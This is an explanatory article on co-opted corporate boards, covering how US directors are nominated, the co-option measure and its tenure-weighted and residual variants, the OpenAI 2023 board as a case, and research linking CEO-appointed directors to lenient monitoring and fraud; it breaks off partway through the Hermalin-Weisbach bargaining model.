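# Directors appointed under a sitting CEO and how well they monitor

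## How do directors get their seats, and where can the CEO influence the choice?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its managers, and one of the board's main jobs is to judge the chief executive officer (CEO), who heads those managers. Directors retire and new ones replace them, so a CEO who stays ten years may end up with an almost entirely new board. Finance researchers call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current CEO took office, whether or not the CEO influenced the choice. A board with many such directors is a co-opted board. The suspicion is that directors who got their seats under a CEO, and perhaps thanks to that CEO, will judge the CEO leniently. How seriously to take this suspicion depends partly on how directors get their seats.

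### What a board does and who sits on it

The board hires the CEO, assesses the CEO's performance, sets the CEO's pay and finds a replacement when things go badly. Researchers call the last three tasks monitoring. Directors also give advice, which many of them seem to consider the larger part of their work. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of the research, cites a questionnaire from the early 1990s in which 75% of directors said they set strategy, policy or overall direction, 45% said they oversaw or monitored top management, and 26% mentioned hiring, firing and succession. Only about 4% of those directors were American, so the answers are weak evidence about US boards.

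Adams and colleagues doubt that directors can often detect managers' wrongdoing on their own. Directors depend on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists to find it, and mostly influence detection indirectly, by choosing the auditor and controlling accounting practices.

Directors are classed as inside, affiliated or independent, depending on their ties to the company. Inside directors are employees, usually the CEO and perhaps one or two other executives. Affiliated directors, also called gray directors, are not employees but have business, family or similar ties to the company or its managers. Examples include a lawyer whose firm bills the company and the CEO's sister-in-law. Independent directors have neither a job at the company nor ties of that kind. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), which introduced the field's standard measure of co-option, covers the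 boards of about 1,500 large and mid-sized US companies from 1996 to 2010. The average board had just under ten members, and 69% of them were independent.

These categories matter because an inside director who votes to dismiss the CEO is voting against their boss, and a gray director who does so may lose a contract. For decades, researchers and regulators therefore treated the share of independent directors as the best available sign that a board could monitor the CEO.

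### From vacancy to vote

When a director of a large US company retires, the board decides whether to fill the seat. If it does, the nominating committee, a small group of directors, is formally responsible for finding candidates who meet criteria that the whole board has approved. The CEO normally sits on the board and so has a say in those criteria. If they call for a serving chief executive with experience in the same industry, few people will qualify, and the CEO may well know most of them.

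Then come the names. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, went through these disclosures for directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019. Search firms had recommended 42% of them and sitting independent directors 29%. The CEO had recommended about 15%, and other executives a further 5%. Most of the rest got their seats through agreements with large shareholders or through mergers and similar deals. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some directors had more than one sponsor.)

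Management openly put forward about one in five new independent directors, but the true share is probably higher. Companies disclosed a source for only 5,590 of the 20,746 appointments (27%), and Ferri and colleagues find some evidence that companies were less likely to disclose the source when it was probably the CEO. They conclude that their sample understates the CEO's role and overstates that of search firms.

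Ferri and colleagues found few signs that committees accept the CEO's candidates because CEOs know impressive people whom the other directors could not reach. Compared with people whom independent directors had recommended, the CEO's candidates had no better executive experience, less board experience and smaller professional networks, and share prices did not react more favourably to their appointment. The CEO's candidates were also more common at companies where the CEO was powerful, for instance where the CEO also chaired the board. Ferri and colleagues read this as support for the view that strong CEOs bring in people they expect to be loyal. That reading is reasonable, though the pattern of appointments cannot show what anyone intended.

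Using a search firm is some safeguard against CEO influence because it widens the field of candidates, but it makes little difference to how often the new director already has a direct professional tie to the CEO. Only 26% of search firms' picks had a direct tie to anyone on the board, meaning that they had worked at the same company as a sitting director or served on another board with one, compared with 42% of independent directors' picks. But among the picks with such a tie, 70% of the search firms' had one to the CEO, compared with 49% of the independent directors'. Multiplying these shares gives a direct tie to the CEO for about 18% of all search-firm picks and about 21% of all independent directors' picks.

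The SEC evidently foresaw that a CEO could get around its disclosure rule by going through an outside party. If a CEO asks an outside party to evaluate a particular person, and that party then recommends the person to the committee, the company has to name both the CEO and the outside party as sources.

Hewlett-Packard is a well-known example of a CEO taking part more directly. In 2011 its nominating committee let the new CEO, Léo Apotheker, sit on a special committee searching for new directors. The special committee chose four people with professional ties to him, and investors and the firms that advise them on voting heavily criticised the board.

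Next the committee interviews the people on its shortlist. The CEO commonly meets them too, which makes sense because the new director will have to work with the CEO and the candidate will want to know what the job involves. These meetings also give the CEO something close to a veto. A lukewarm remark may be enough to move the committee on to the next name, and outsiders will not learn of it. Ferri and colleagues could observe only the people who won seats, so they could not detect this kind of influence in their data.

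The committee then settles on a name, and the board puts together its slate, the list of candidates it proposes to shareholders. Formally, the committee has the final word and executives can only suggest candidates, as Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) note in an earlier version of *Searching for Directors*. In practice, according to Coles and colleagues, CEOs at the very least approve the slate.

Shareholders vote last, at the annual meeting, and their vote rarely decides who joins the board. There is normally one candidate for each seat, and the slate almost always wins; Coles and colleagues cite research from 1998 and 2009 on this point. The main exception is a proxy fight, in which dissident shareholders put up their own candidates, but this is relatively rare. When a seat falls empty between annual meetings, the company's bylaws usually let the board fill it at once, so shareholders first vote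 on a director who is already serving. Anyone who wants to influence the choice therefore has to do so before the vote, and the CEO is well placed to do that.

### What the exchange rules changed

In February 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other corporate failures, the chairman of the SEC asked the US stock exchanges to review their standards for listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange's *Corporate Governance Rule Proposals* (2002), released that August, would require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They would also require three committees of only independent directors: one to nominate directors, one to set executives' pay and one to oversee the audit. The nominating committee would identify candidates and either select the nominees or recommend them to the board. It would also have sole authority to hire and dismiss any search firm, which would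 remove one way for management to influence the choice of directors.

The SEC (2003) approved the final rules in November of the following year, along with a set from Nasdaq, the other main US exchange. Both sets required a majority of independent directors, but FindLaw's *SEC Approves Final NYSE and Nasdaq Corporate Governance Standards* lists fully independent nominating and pay committees as an additional requirement for NYSE companies. Under the NYSE's rules, a company in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes need not have the independent majority or those two committees.

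Everything in these rules hangs on the word "independent". The SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2003) sets out the NYSE's test. The board must first determine that the director has no material relationship with the company. Beyond that, certain facts rule a director out, in each case until three years after they have ceased to apply:

- The director works for the company, or a close relative is one of its executives.
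- The director or a close relative receives more than $100,000 a year directly from the company, leaving aside directors' fees and certain pensions.
- The director or a close relative works for the company's auditor.
- The director or a close relative is an executive at another company whose pay committee includes one of this company's executives.
- The director works for a business, or a close relative is an executive of one, whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

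Nasdaq's version used different thresholds, such as $60,000 for direct payments, but followed the same logic. Every item concerns a job, a payment or a family tie. Neither who proposed the director nor when the director joined affects the result. A retired executive from another industry who has never done business with the company would pass, even if the CEO is a friend of twenty years and suggested the appointment. The board could still decide that the friendship matters, since the NYSE told boards to consider all relevant circumstances, but the test doesn't require it to.

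The CEO's formal role in nominating directors almost disappeared. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, counted a CEO as involved in choosing directors if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved CEO appointed fewer independent directors and more gray ones. When they did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. Coles and colleagues used the same measure on their large sample of US companies and found that the proportion with an involved CEO fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010.

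That is a big change in the formal rules, but it removed the CEO from only one committee and left other ways to influence the choice. Committee members still see the CEO at every board meeting and rely on the CEO's account of what the company needs. They sensibly want someone the CEO can work with, so they ask for the CEO's view. They may themselves have joined under the same CEO, and because the independence test ignores when directors were appointed, a nominating committee can consist entirely of co-opted directors and still comply. The best evidence that the CEO's influence survived comes from the appointments Ferri and colleagues studied. All of them were made years after the new rules took effect, and management was still the declared source of a fifth of the new independent directors.

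### Where the idea of a captured board comes from

The word "cooptation" is older than the research on boards, and it first had a broader meaning. In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick published *TVA and the Grass Roots*, a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied power in the American South. He used the word for the way an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability. The agency brought in powerful local interests and gained their support, and in return it let them shape its policy. Selznick's term thus covered influence in both directions, while later work on company boards emphasises the influence that a CEO may gain over the directors.

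Doubts about whether boards supervise anyone came from fieldwork. Myles Mace interviewed directors and executives for a 1971 book and, as Adams and colleagues summarise it, found that boards gave advice, stepped in during a crisis and exerted "some sort of discipline". That discipline came largely from the CEO knowing he would periodically have to appear before a group of his peers. In 1989, Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver described boards so passive that they provided little discipline. The same year, Sydney Finkelstein and Donald Hambrick argued that CEOs could co-opt a board by appointing sympathetic directors, which is close to the present meaning of "co-opt".

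Some of this may be out of date. Adams and colleagues also cite later work according to which boards became more active during the 1990s, and they note that CEOs had become increasingly likely to be dismissed since the 1970s. Even so, in 2005, with the new exchange rules in force, the activist investor Carl Icahn was still calling board members "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching".

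Icahn's complaint is hard to test directly because outsiders seldom know who appointed whom or why. Coles and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at when each director joined the board. Company filings give that date and the date the CEO took office, so anyone can count a board's co-opted directors by comparing the two.

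## How is a co-opted board measured?

Coles and colleagues turn the comparison of dates into a number between 0 and 1, the share of the board that is co-opted:

$$\text{Co-option} = \frac{\text{number of co-opted directors}}{\text{board size}}$$

At 0, every director was there before the CEO took over. At 1, every director arrived afterwards.

An invented board has ten directors, eight of them independent. The CEO took office six years ago, after some years as an ordinary director. Five directors, four of them independent, have joined since then and have served for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. The other five, including the CEO, have served for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 years. Independence is 8/10 = 0.8 and co-option is 5/10 = 0.5.

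### Adjusting for years of service

The plain count gives a director who joined last month the same weight as one who has worked beside the CEO for a decade. Coles and colleagues suspected that co-opted directors grow closer to the CEO, and gain influence on the board, the longer they serve. Their tenure-weighted co-option therefore adds up years of service instead of heads:

$$\text{Tenure-weighted co-option} = \frac{\sum_i T_i \, C_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

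Here $T_i$ is the number of years director $i$ has served, and $C_i$ is 1 if that director is co-opted and 0 if not. On the invented board, the co-opted directors have served 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 years in total. The whole board has served 60, so the result is 15/60 = 0.25, even though co-opted directors hold half the seats.

Co-opted directors have by definition served for less time than the rest, so the weighted figure is always below the plain one, except on boards where both are 0 or both are 1. The weighted figure also rises when nobody joins or leaves. If all ten directors stay for another five years, co-option remains 0.5 while the weighted figure rises to 40/110, or about 0.36. The choice between the two matters little for ranking boards, since their correlation in the data is 0.93.

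Another adjustment concerns the CEO's own time in office. Directors retire, so co-option tends to rise the longer a CEO stays, and a high figure may mean only that the CEO has been around for a long time. To take this out, Coles and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts co-option from CEO tenure and keep what is left over:

$$\text{Residual co-option} = \text{Co-option} - (a + b \times \text{CEO tenure})$$

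A positive residual means that a board has more co-opted directors than is usual for a CEO with that many years in office. The averages and standard deviations that Coles and colleagues report imply a line starting at roughly 0.2 and rising by a little over 0.03 a year. On that line, typical co-option under a six-year CEO is about 0.4, so the invented board has a residual of about +0.1. (They compute a residual for the tenure-weighted version in the same way.)

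The standard deviation, a measure of how widely boards differ, is 0.32 for co-option and 0.22 for residual co-option, the part that CEO tenure does not explain. Since (0.22/0.32)² is about 0.47, tenure accounts for roughly half of the variation in co-option. This large share is why critics ask whether co-option merely stands in for tenure, but boards still differ a good deal among CEOs who have served equally long.

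### Co-option and independence together

None of these figures separates independent co-opted directors from the CEO's subordinates and business contacts, so Coles and colleagues sort directors by both independence and joining date. The table gives each group's share of the invented board, followed in brackets by the average for companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, from 1996 to 2010. Subtraction gives the averages for groups without a named measure and for non-co-opted directors who are not independent.

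| | Joined after the CEO took office | Already on the board | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | Co-opted independence: 0.4 (0.35) | Non-co-opted independence: 0.4 (0.34) | Independence: 0.8 (0.69) |
| **Not independent** | Co-opted non-independence: 0.1 (0.12) | Non-co-opted non-independence: 0.1 (0.19) | 0.2 (0.31) |
| **Total** | Co-option: 0.5 (0.47) | 0.5 (0.53) | 1 |

Non-co-opted independence is the share of the board made up of independent directors who joined before the CEO took office. Coles and colleagues regard these directors as the most likely to be truly independent, and they link a larger share of them to CEOs being dismissed more readily and paid less. On the average board, they held about a third of the seats. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that these directors could usually be outvoted, since boards mostly decide by majority.

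Board independence and co-option are almost uncorrelated (−0.07). When Coles and colleagues grouped boards by how long the CEO had served, from a year or less to more than ten years, independence stayed at around 69% throughout, while co-option rose steadily because new independent directors were replacing old ones.

Suppose the invented board's four longer-serving independent directors retire over the next four years and four new independent directors replace them. Independence stays at 0.8, so a check against the stock exchange rules would show no change. But co-option rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and non-co-opted independence falls from 0.4 to zero.

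The averages are old, and the 0.47 figure, which describes boards of at least sixteen years ago, may no longer hold. A Temple University data page has company-by-company co-option figures for 1996 to 2022, kept up to date by Coles and colleagues, but no summary of them.

Even this simple count takes some care. The commercial database behind the study had two sets of identification numbers for directors, both with gaps, and using only one would lose 12% to 23% of the records. Researchers studying dismissals also have to identify the board that made the decision. If a company holds its annual meeting every March, Coles and colleagues match a dismissal in August 2002 to the board elected that March, and one in February 2002 to the board elected in March 2001.

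### Unwelcome directors and founders

The definition ignores how a director got the seat, so it is sometimes misleading. Suppose an activist investor, who buys shares to press for changes, wins two seats on the invented board against the CEO's wishes, and two of the longer-serving independent directors leave. The CEO's position has weakened, but co-option rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and non-co-opted independence falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the same changes as if the CEO had brought in two friends.

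Coles and colleagues recognise that a CEO has much less influence over directors brought in by activist investors. Counting these directors as co-opted probably makes co-opted boards look tougher than they are. Activists tend to target companies that are doing badly, where the CEO is already more likely to lose the job, so some of the "co-opted" directors on the board at a dismissal will have joined to bring it about.

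Co-option is harder to interpret when the CEO is a founder. If the founder has been CEO from the start, every later director counts as co-opted, including any whom outside investors insisted on. Co-option will be close to 1 whether the founder filled the board with allies or had little say in it.

Nvidia, the chip company, is an extreme example. In November 2026, it announced that Jensen Huang, a co-founder, had resigned as CEO and director after 33 years at the company (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In*). Any director who joined in those years was co-opted while Huang was CEO. Under a successor, the directors who stay on all become non-co-opted, although they are the same people.

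Residual co-option is also misleading here. On the rough line above, typical co-option after 33 years would be about 1.3, but the maximum is 1. A board whose members all joined under the founder would therefore have a residual of about −0.3 and appear less co-opted than expected.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) listed the four remaining directors: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, had also been directors, so the board had six members. A majority was four, so unless Altman or Brockman voted for the dismissal, all four of the others must have.

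Altman became CEO in March 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* reported that he would be its CEO. OpenAI (2019) lists Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley among the directors as of 11 March. Toner joined on 8 September 2021, and OpenAI (2021) quotes Altman as "delighted to add her leadership to our board". Toner was thus a co-opted director, and a little over two years later she almost certainly voted to remove Altman.

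The measure does better for the board as a whole. Only Toner had joined under Altman, so co-option was 1/6, or 0.17. The rough line puts the typical figure for a CEO of nearly five years at about 0.36. A board with unusually few co-opted directors dismissed its CEO, as one would expect from the theory. But this is only one case, and an unusual one, because OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit and its independent directors held no shares in the business.

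The label "non-co-opted" is also questionable here. According to a post by OpenAI, the board in early 2018 consisted of Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky. D'Angelo and McCauley joined in the following year or so, when Altman was already a director and may well have had a say in their appointment. They count as non-co-opted only because Altman was not yet CEO. The same thing can happen at any company that promotes a sitting director to CEO.

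*Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates Altman's formal reinstatement to 29 November. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor name three directors: Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner had lost their seats. OpenAI (2024) announced in March 2024 that three more directors were joining and Altman was returning to the board, bringing it to seven members.

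The co-opted share of the new board depends on when Altman's tenure as CEO is taken to begin. If it began in 2019, two of the three initial directors were co-opted (0.67), as were five of the seven directors by March 2024 (0.71), leaving Altman's own seat out of the co-opted count. If it began with his reinstatement, Taylor and Summers joined at the same time as the CEO and don't count as co-opted, so the share was initially 0 and later three of seven (0.43). The formula doesn't specify which start date to use. The earlier one seems more sensible, because a CEO who returns after less than two weeks is hardly new to the job.

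Neither figure reflects how the new directors were chosen. In the message to staff, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with his side to reach the settlement, which suggests that the people who had dismissed him helped decide who would replace them. Taylor and Summers then oversaw an outside law firm's review of the affair. They owed their seats to a deal that put Altman back in charge, but it would be too simple to call them his picks.

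D'Angelo was still on the board in March 2026, when Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy listed its members. That September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported Paul Christiano's appointment. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and then founded a nonprofit in the same field. Counting from 2019, he is co-opted too, but we can't tell from that label how closely he will question the CEO.

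### What a joining date can tell

A director's joining date shows whether the CEO was in office at the time and so could have used that position to influence the appointment. It doesn't show whether the CEO did so, or whether the director feels loyal as a result. The date is therefore weak evidence about any single director, and Toner's case is a good reason not to predict anyone's vote from it.

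Researchers could instead use companies' disclosures of who recommended each director. These come closer to what researchers want to know, but Ferri and colleagues found that most appointments have no disclosed source. Joining dates are available for nearly every director at every large company, and companies can't easily distort them. A measure based on these dates is crude, but across thousands of boards it can still detect a real difference in behaviour, provided that its errors don't all run in the same direction. Founder-led companies are the main worry, because nearly all of them get a high figure whatever their boards are like.

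## Why might directors chosen under a CEO go easy on that CEO?

Suppose a company's profits have fallen two years running and its board must decide whether to keep the CEO. An independent director who joined three years ago, under this CEO, votes to keep him or her for another year. That vote may be right. If it is too lenient, there are at least six possible reasons, and they call for different remedies. Keeping the CEO out of the search for directors would help if the director is lenient out of gratitude, but not if the two became friends while serving on the board. Limiting how long directors can serve might work better in that case.

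### Six possible mechanisms

The CEO may have looked for someone sympathetic. In that case, the director was inclined to trust executives, or at least this one, before joining the board rather than because of it, and signs of this should be visible before the appointment.

A board seat brings money and prestige, so a director who gets one through the CEO may feel they owe something in return. This gratitude begins only with the appointment, and the same director could be tough on a different CEO while serving on another board.

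Friendship and shared background can influence directors no matter who appointed them. A director who went to college with the CEO, or once worked with them, may find it hard to vote to dismiss them. Directors may also give more credit to a CEO whose career resembles their own.

The most innocent explanation is that these directors share the CEO's beliefs about strategy. A director who joined because they agreed with the CEO's plan to expand in Asia may see two bad years as a necessary part of a good plan. That would explain patience with poor results or heavy spending, but it would hardly explain silence about false accounts.

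Directors may also go easy on the CEO out of fear. The CEO approves the slate of nominees and might keep a difficult director off it next year, and CEOs at other companies may hear about it. This fear should be strongest among directors who need the income or hope for more board seats.

A director may also have voted for an acquisition that is now losing money. Calling the CEO a failure would mean admitting that this vote was a mistake, and directors accumulate more such votes every year.

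### Directors who hired the CEO

Directors who joined the board before the CEO took office normally helped hire the CEO. They don't owe the CEO their seats, and they probably remember the other candidates and can compare the CEO with them.

Directors who hired the CEO otherwise have as much reason to be lenient as those who joined later. They have worked with the CEO throughout the CEO's tenure, so they have had at least as long to become friends. They approved the hiring and have since approved at least as many of the CEO's plans. The CEO can also try to keep them off the slate of nominees. Coles and colleagues quote Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, as saying that pushing a CEO for answers gets harder the longer directors serve, which would apply to these directors too.

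Coles and colleagues found that boards with many longer-serving independent directors monitored more strictly. If familiarity, past votes or fear were the main cause of leniency, these boards should be no tougher than others, and perhaps softer. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that the main cause is something specific to being appointed under the CEO, either gratitude or the CEO's choice of people who were already friendly or like-minded.

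### Choosing sympathetic people

Shivdasani and Yermack found that share prices reacted more weakly to the appointment of independent directors when the CEO was involved in choosing them, in US data from 1994 to 1996. This is some evidence that CEOs select lenient directors, since investors apparently saw a difference between these directors and other independent ones. But companies that let the CEO help choose directors may also have differed in other ways that investors disliked. In the working-paper version, directors appointed with the CEO's involvement were also more likely to sit on many other boards, and a CEO who wants light supervision may get it from a stranger with too little time as easily as from a friend.

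More direct evidence comes from people who had put their opinions of a company in writing before joining its board. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied sell-side analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. Sell-side analysts work for brokers and publish advice on which shares to buy. Among those who became directors, 82.0% of recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for other analysts. They were also relatively poor at their jobs. Their enthusiasm came before the board seat, so gratitude for the seat can't explain it, although some may have been trying to get one. Former analysts are also a small and unusual group of directors.

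CEOs can also favor director candidates who resemble them. James Westphal and Edward Zajac's 1995 paper *Who Shall Govern?* studied large US companies between 1986 and 1991. New directors tended to resemble the CEO in characteristics such as age and professional background when the CEO was powerful relative to the board, and to resemble the existing directors when the board was more powerful. CEOs who were more similar to their boards also tended to receive more generous pay.

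Gender shows a similar pattern in the recent appointments that Ferri and colleagues studied. Women were 24% of the new independent directors recommended by the CEO or other executives, 30% of those recommended by independent directors and 38% of those recommended by search firms. Where the CEO was a woman, women made up 40% of the directors whom she or other executives recommended, though there were few such cases. Executives may recommend people like themselves without planning to weaken the board, because people tend to know others like themselves. Levati and Lalanne found that executive directors who got their jobs through a referral resembled the person who referred them in several ways.

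### Friends and former colleagues

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of the 100 largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the CEO if the two had at least two things in common from a list that included university, military service, home region and industry. By the usual test, 87% of boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62% when socially tied directors were not counted as independent. Boards that were independent by both measures paid the CEO less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss a CEO after poor results.

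Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate reached similar conclusions in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), a study of S&P 1500 companies. Powerful CEOs were more likely to get directors they had outside ties to. To estimate the effect of these ties, Fracassi and Tate used director deaths and retirements, which change the number of ties on a board for reasons that mostly have little to do with the company's performance. More ties meant lower company value, especially where other checks on the CEO were weak, and more acquisitions that destroyed value.

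Neither study quite separates the effect of friendship from that of gratitude. A director with an old tie to the CEO often joined the board under that CEO and so may also feel grateful. When that director retires, the board loses both the friendship and any gratitude, so a change in monitoring afterward could be due to either.

The kind of tie also seems to matter. *Director Appointments*, by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, examined 9,923 appointments from 2003 to 2014. People with professional ties to the existing board made up 13% of potential candidates but 69% of new directors. Professional ties to the CEO were associated with a weaker share-price reaction and fewer shareholder votes, whereas educational and social ties had little effect. Lalanne's *Social Networks and Job Referrals in Recruitment* (2018) examined large listed US companies between 2004 and 2008. New directors who came by referral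 were 10.5 percentage points more likely than others to share a professional tie with a sitting director, but no more likely to share a university, army or leisure tie. Perhaps university ties matter less because many people who attended the same university have never met.

### Appointment ties and fraud

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) offers the most direct comparison between appointment and shared background. The study covers 2,736 companies from 1996 to 2006, for a total of 17,797 company-years (one company observed for one year). It includes 309 fraud cases in which the CEO was among the accused, covering 873 company-years, or about 5% of the total. The cases come from a database of federal enforcement actions over misstated accounts, the SEC's litigation records, and shareholder lawsuits, so they include allegations as well as proven fraud.

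Khanna and colleagues measured two kinds of connection:

- Appointment ties were the share of the four top executives below the CEO who got their posts during the CEO's tenure and, separately, the share of directors who did. The directors' share is essentially co-option.
- Network ties came from past employers, education and membership of social organisations.

Close ties between a CEO and other executives could make fraud easier, because committing it usually takes some help, or at least people who keep quiet. But they could also help prevent it. A CEO who knows the other executives well may notice trouble early, and colleagues on good terms with the CEO may find it easier to warn that a practice is illegal.

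There is an awkward problem with any study of fraud, which is that researchers see only the cases somebody caught:

$$P(\text{observed fraud}) = P(\text{fraud}) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{fraud})$$

If 10% of companies in one group commit fraud and half of the frauds come to light, the observed rate is 5%. The observed rate is also 5% in a group where 20% commit fraud and a quarter of the frauds come to light, although fraud is twice as common there. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a bivariate probit, a statistical model that estimates the chance of fraud and the chance of detection together. The method depends on assumptions about what drives each, but it is better than treating every company without a known case as honest. They also allowed for how long the CEO had served.

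Both appointment measures were associated with a higher chance of fraud and a lower chance of detection. At companies with more appointment ties, frauds took longer to discover, and the CEO was less likely to lose the job afterward. Ties from past jobs, schools and clubs had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

An earlier summary in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014) was a little less clear-cut. It reports that the estimates for network ties confirmed some earlier findings about such ties and fraud. The outcomes that network ties seemed not to affect were mainly detection, dismissal and the number of people charged. It also reports that the results for appointment ties held up when deaths of CEOs, executives and directors, and the remoteness of a company's headquarters, were used as sources of variation less likely to be related to fraud itself.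 Of the usual checks on management, only an independent audit committee helped offset the effect of appointment ties.

Khanna and colleagues use loyalty to explain why appointment ties predicted fraud but network ties didn't. Someone who owes a post to the CEO may feel loyal, while an old classmate may feel little loyalty and could even be a rival. If a common background were enough to make people protect a CEO, network ties should have predicted fraud too, so the result counts against similarity as the main mechanism.

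This evidence supports gratitude as an explanation but doesn't rule out others. The CEO may have appointed people who were already likely to be loyal. Executives also depend on the CEO for their jobs, which could explain their silence even without gratitude, but not the result for directors.

The failure to find an effect for network ties is also weaker evidence than the effect found for appointments, because joining dates are easy to measure accurately while a shared employer or university is a poor guide to who actually knows whom. In the 2023 version of their paper, Ferri and colleagues report that 30% of the new directors recommended by management had a direct professional tie to someone on the board, and that 81% of those had one to the CEO. So about 24% had a recorded tie to the CEO, even though the CEO or another executive had personally recommended all of them. Such records probably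 miss many real acquaintances, which would make the effect of friendship look smaller than it is.

The fraud results also don't contradict Hwang and Kim's results on pay. Directors can easily and legally approve a generous bonus for a CEO they like, but they may need a much stronger sense of obligation to help hide a fraud.

### The same directors on other boards

A good way to tell gratitude from selection is to look at how the same person behaves on boards where they don't owe their seat to the CEO. The 2023 version of the paper by Ferri and colleagues comes close to this, using shareholders' votes when directors stood for re-election. A high vote against a director often means the director backed management on something shareholders opposed. Among directors recommended by management, 20% had more than a fifth of the votes go against them at least once, compared with 13% of those recommended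 by independent directors and 8% of those recommended by search firms.

Some of these people had served on other boards, where the three groups had received similar votes. Ferri and colleagues infer from this that management had not simply recommended people with a record of siding with executives. Being recommended by the CEO seems to have affected how they behaved, consciously or not, although the comparison can't establish cause.

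This is probably the best evidence for gratitude, but two other explanations fit the same pattern. The CEO may have chosen a friend who is tough on everyone else, so the leniency existed before the appointment but would never show up on another board. Or shareholders may have been unhappy with the company as a whole, since powerful CEOs recommend more directors. The second explanation looks less likely because, in the 2025 version, Ferri and colleagues report that the difference in votes remains after they account for a range of company characteristics.

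### Fear and careers

Career concerns could make a director either softer or tougher on the CEO. Staying quiet may help a director keep the seat, but being known for missing a scandal may keep the director from getting another. In Levit and Malenko's (2016) model, in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, the effect depends on whether managers or shareholders have more power at most companies. A reputation for going along with managers helps a director win more board seats if managers do, while a reputation for standing up to them is worth more if shareholders do.

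The evidence that fear makes directors go easy on the CEO is mixed. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, found that the link between co-option and corporate misconduct was stronger where directors had more reason to worry about their careers. It was also stronger where the CEO had little power, which would be surprising if directors were afraid of the CEO.

The CEO's candidates may be rewarded. According to the 2023 paper by Ferri and colleagues, three years after joining they were more likely than search firms' picks to still be on the board and to chair it or one of its committees. This doesn't seem to be just because people with contacts on a board fit in better. Independent directors' picks had more such contacts than search firms' picks, but the two groups were about equally likely to have stayed (69% and 68%).

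### Expertise and frank advice

CEOs can reply that they recommend people who know the business and will tell them when they are wrong. A CEO has a lot to gain from a good adviser, and will probably share more information with someone they trust. A board might also knowingly accept the CEO's candidate as one of the concessions it makes to keep a successful CEO.

Cai and colleagues found that connections helped boards bring in new skills and more varied people. Complex companies and those in competitive markets tended to appoint connected directors, and they got better share-price reactions and more votes when they did. *Director Appointments* (2022), a summary of the research from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, adds that connections make coordination easier and searches cheaper. However, these benefits come from ties to the board in general. For ties to the CEO, Cai and colleagues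 found weaker share-price reactions and fewer votes.

The CEO's candidates don't seem less able than other directors. Ferri and colleagues (2023) used an estimate of the value each director adds across all of that director's boards, and found no significant difference between management's picks and those of independent directors. Share prices also reacted similarly to both groups' appointments, unlike in Shivdasani and Yermack's 1990s data. The announcements did not reveal who had recommended the new director, so investors were judging the person and not the CEO's involvement.

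Candour is harder to check, because outsiders don't hear what directors tell a CEO in private. Ferri and colleagues found that, among those who had served on boards before, 10% of management's picks had been an independent chair or lead director, compared with 15% of independent directors' picks. This suggests that CEOs may prefer people who are less used to leading a board and so less likely to challenge them. According to the 2023 version, forceful directors can also make a board work badly, so a preference for milder ones may sometimes be good for the company. But shareholders vote against management's picks more often than against anyone else's, which one would not expect if CEOs were mostly recruiting frank critics.

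## Why would a board let a successful CEO weaken it?

The directors already on a board can turn down the CEO's candidates and, if necessary, dismiss the CEO. Gratitude, friendship and fear may explain why they often do neither, but they might also give way for a sound business reason. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, argued that directors and the CEO negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills empty seats. A CEO who would be hard to replace can ask for a lot, and a board that monitors less closely is one of the easier concessions for the directors to make.

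### The bargain, step by step

Nobody in the model knows at first how able the CEO is, and everyone learns from the company's results. Adams and colleagues, who include both of the model's creators, describe this order of events:

1. The company has its first results under the CEO.
2. The board revises its estimate of the CEO's ability in the light of those results.
3. The board either dismisses the CEO and hires a replacement, or bargains with the CEO over future pay and the make-up of the board.
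4. The board decides whether to obtain a further signal about the CEO's ability. This costs the directors something, such as time and effort, and a more independent board is readier to do it.
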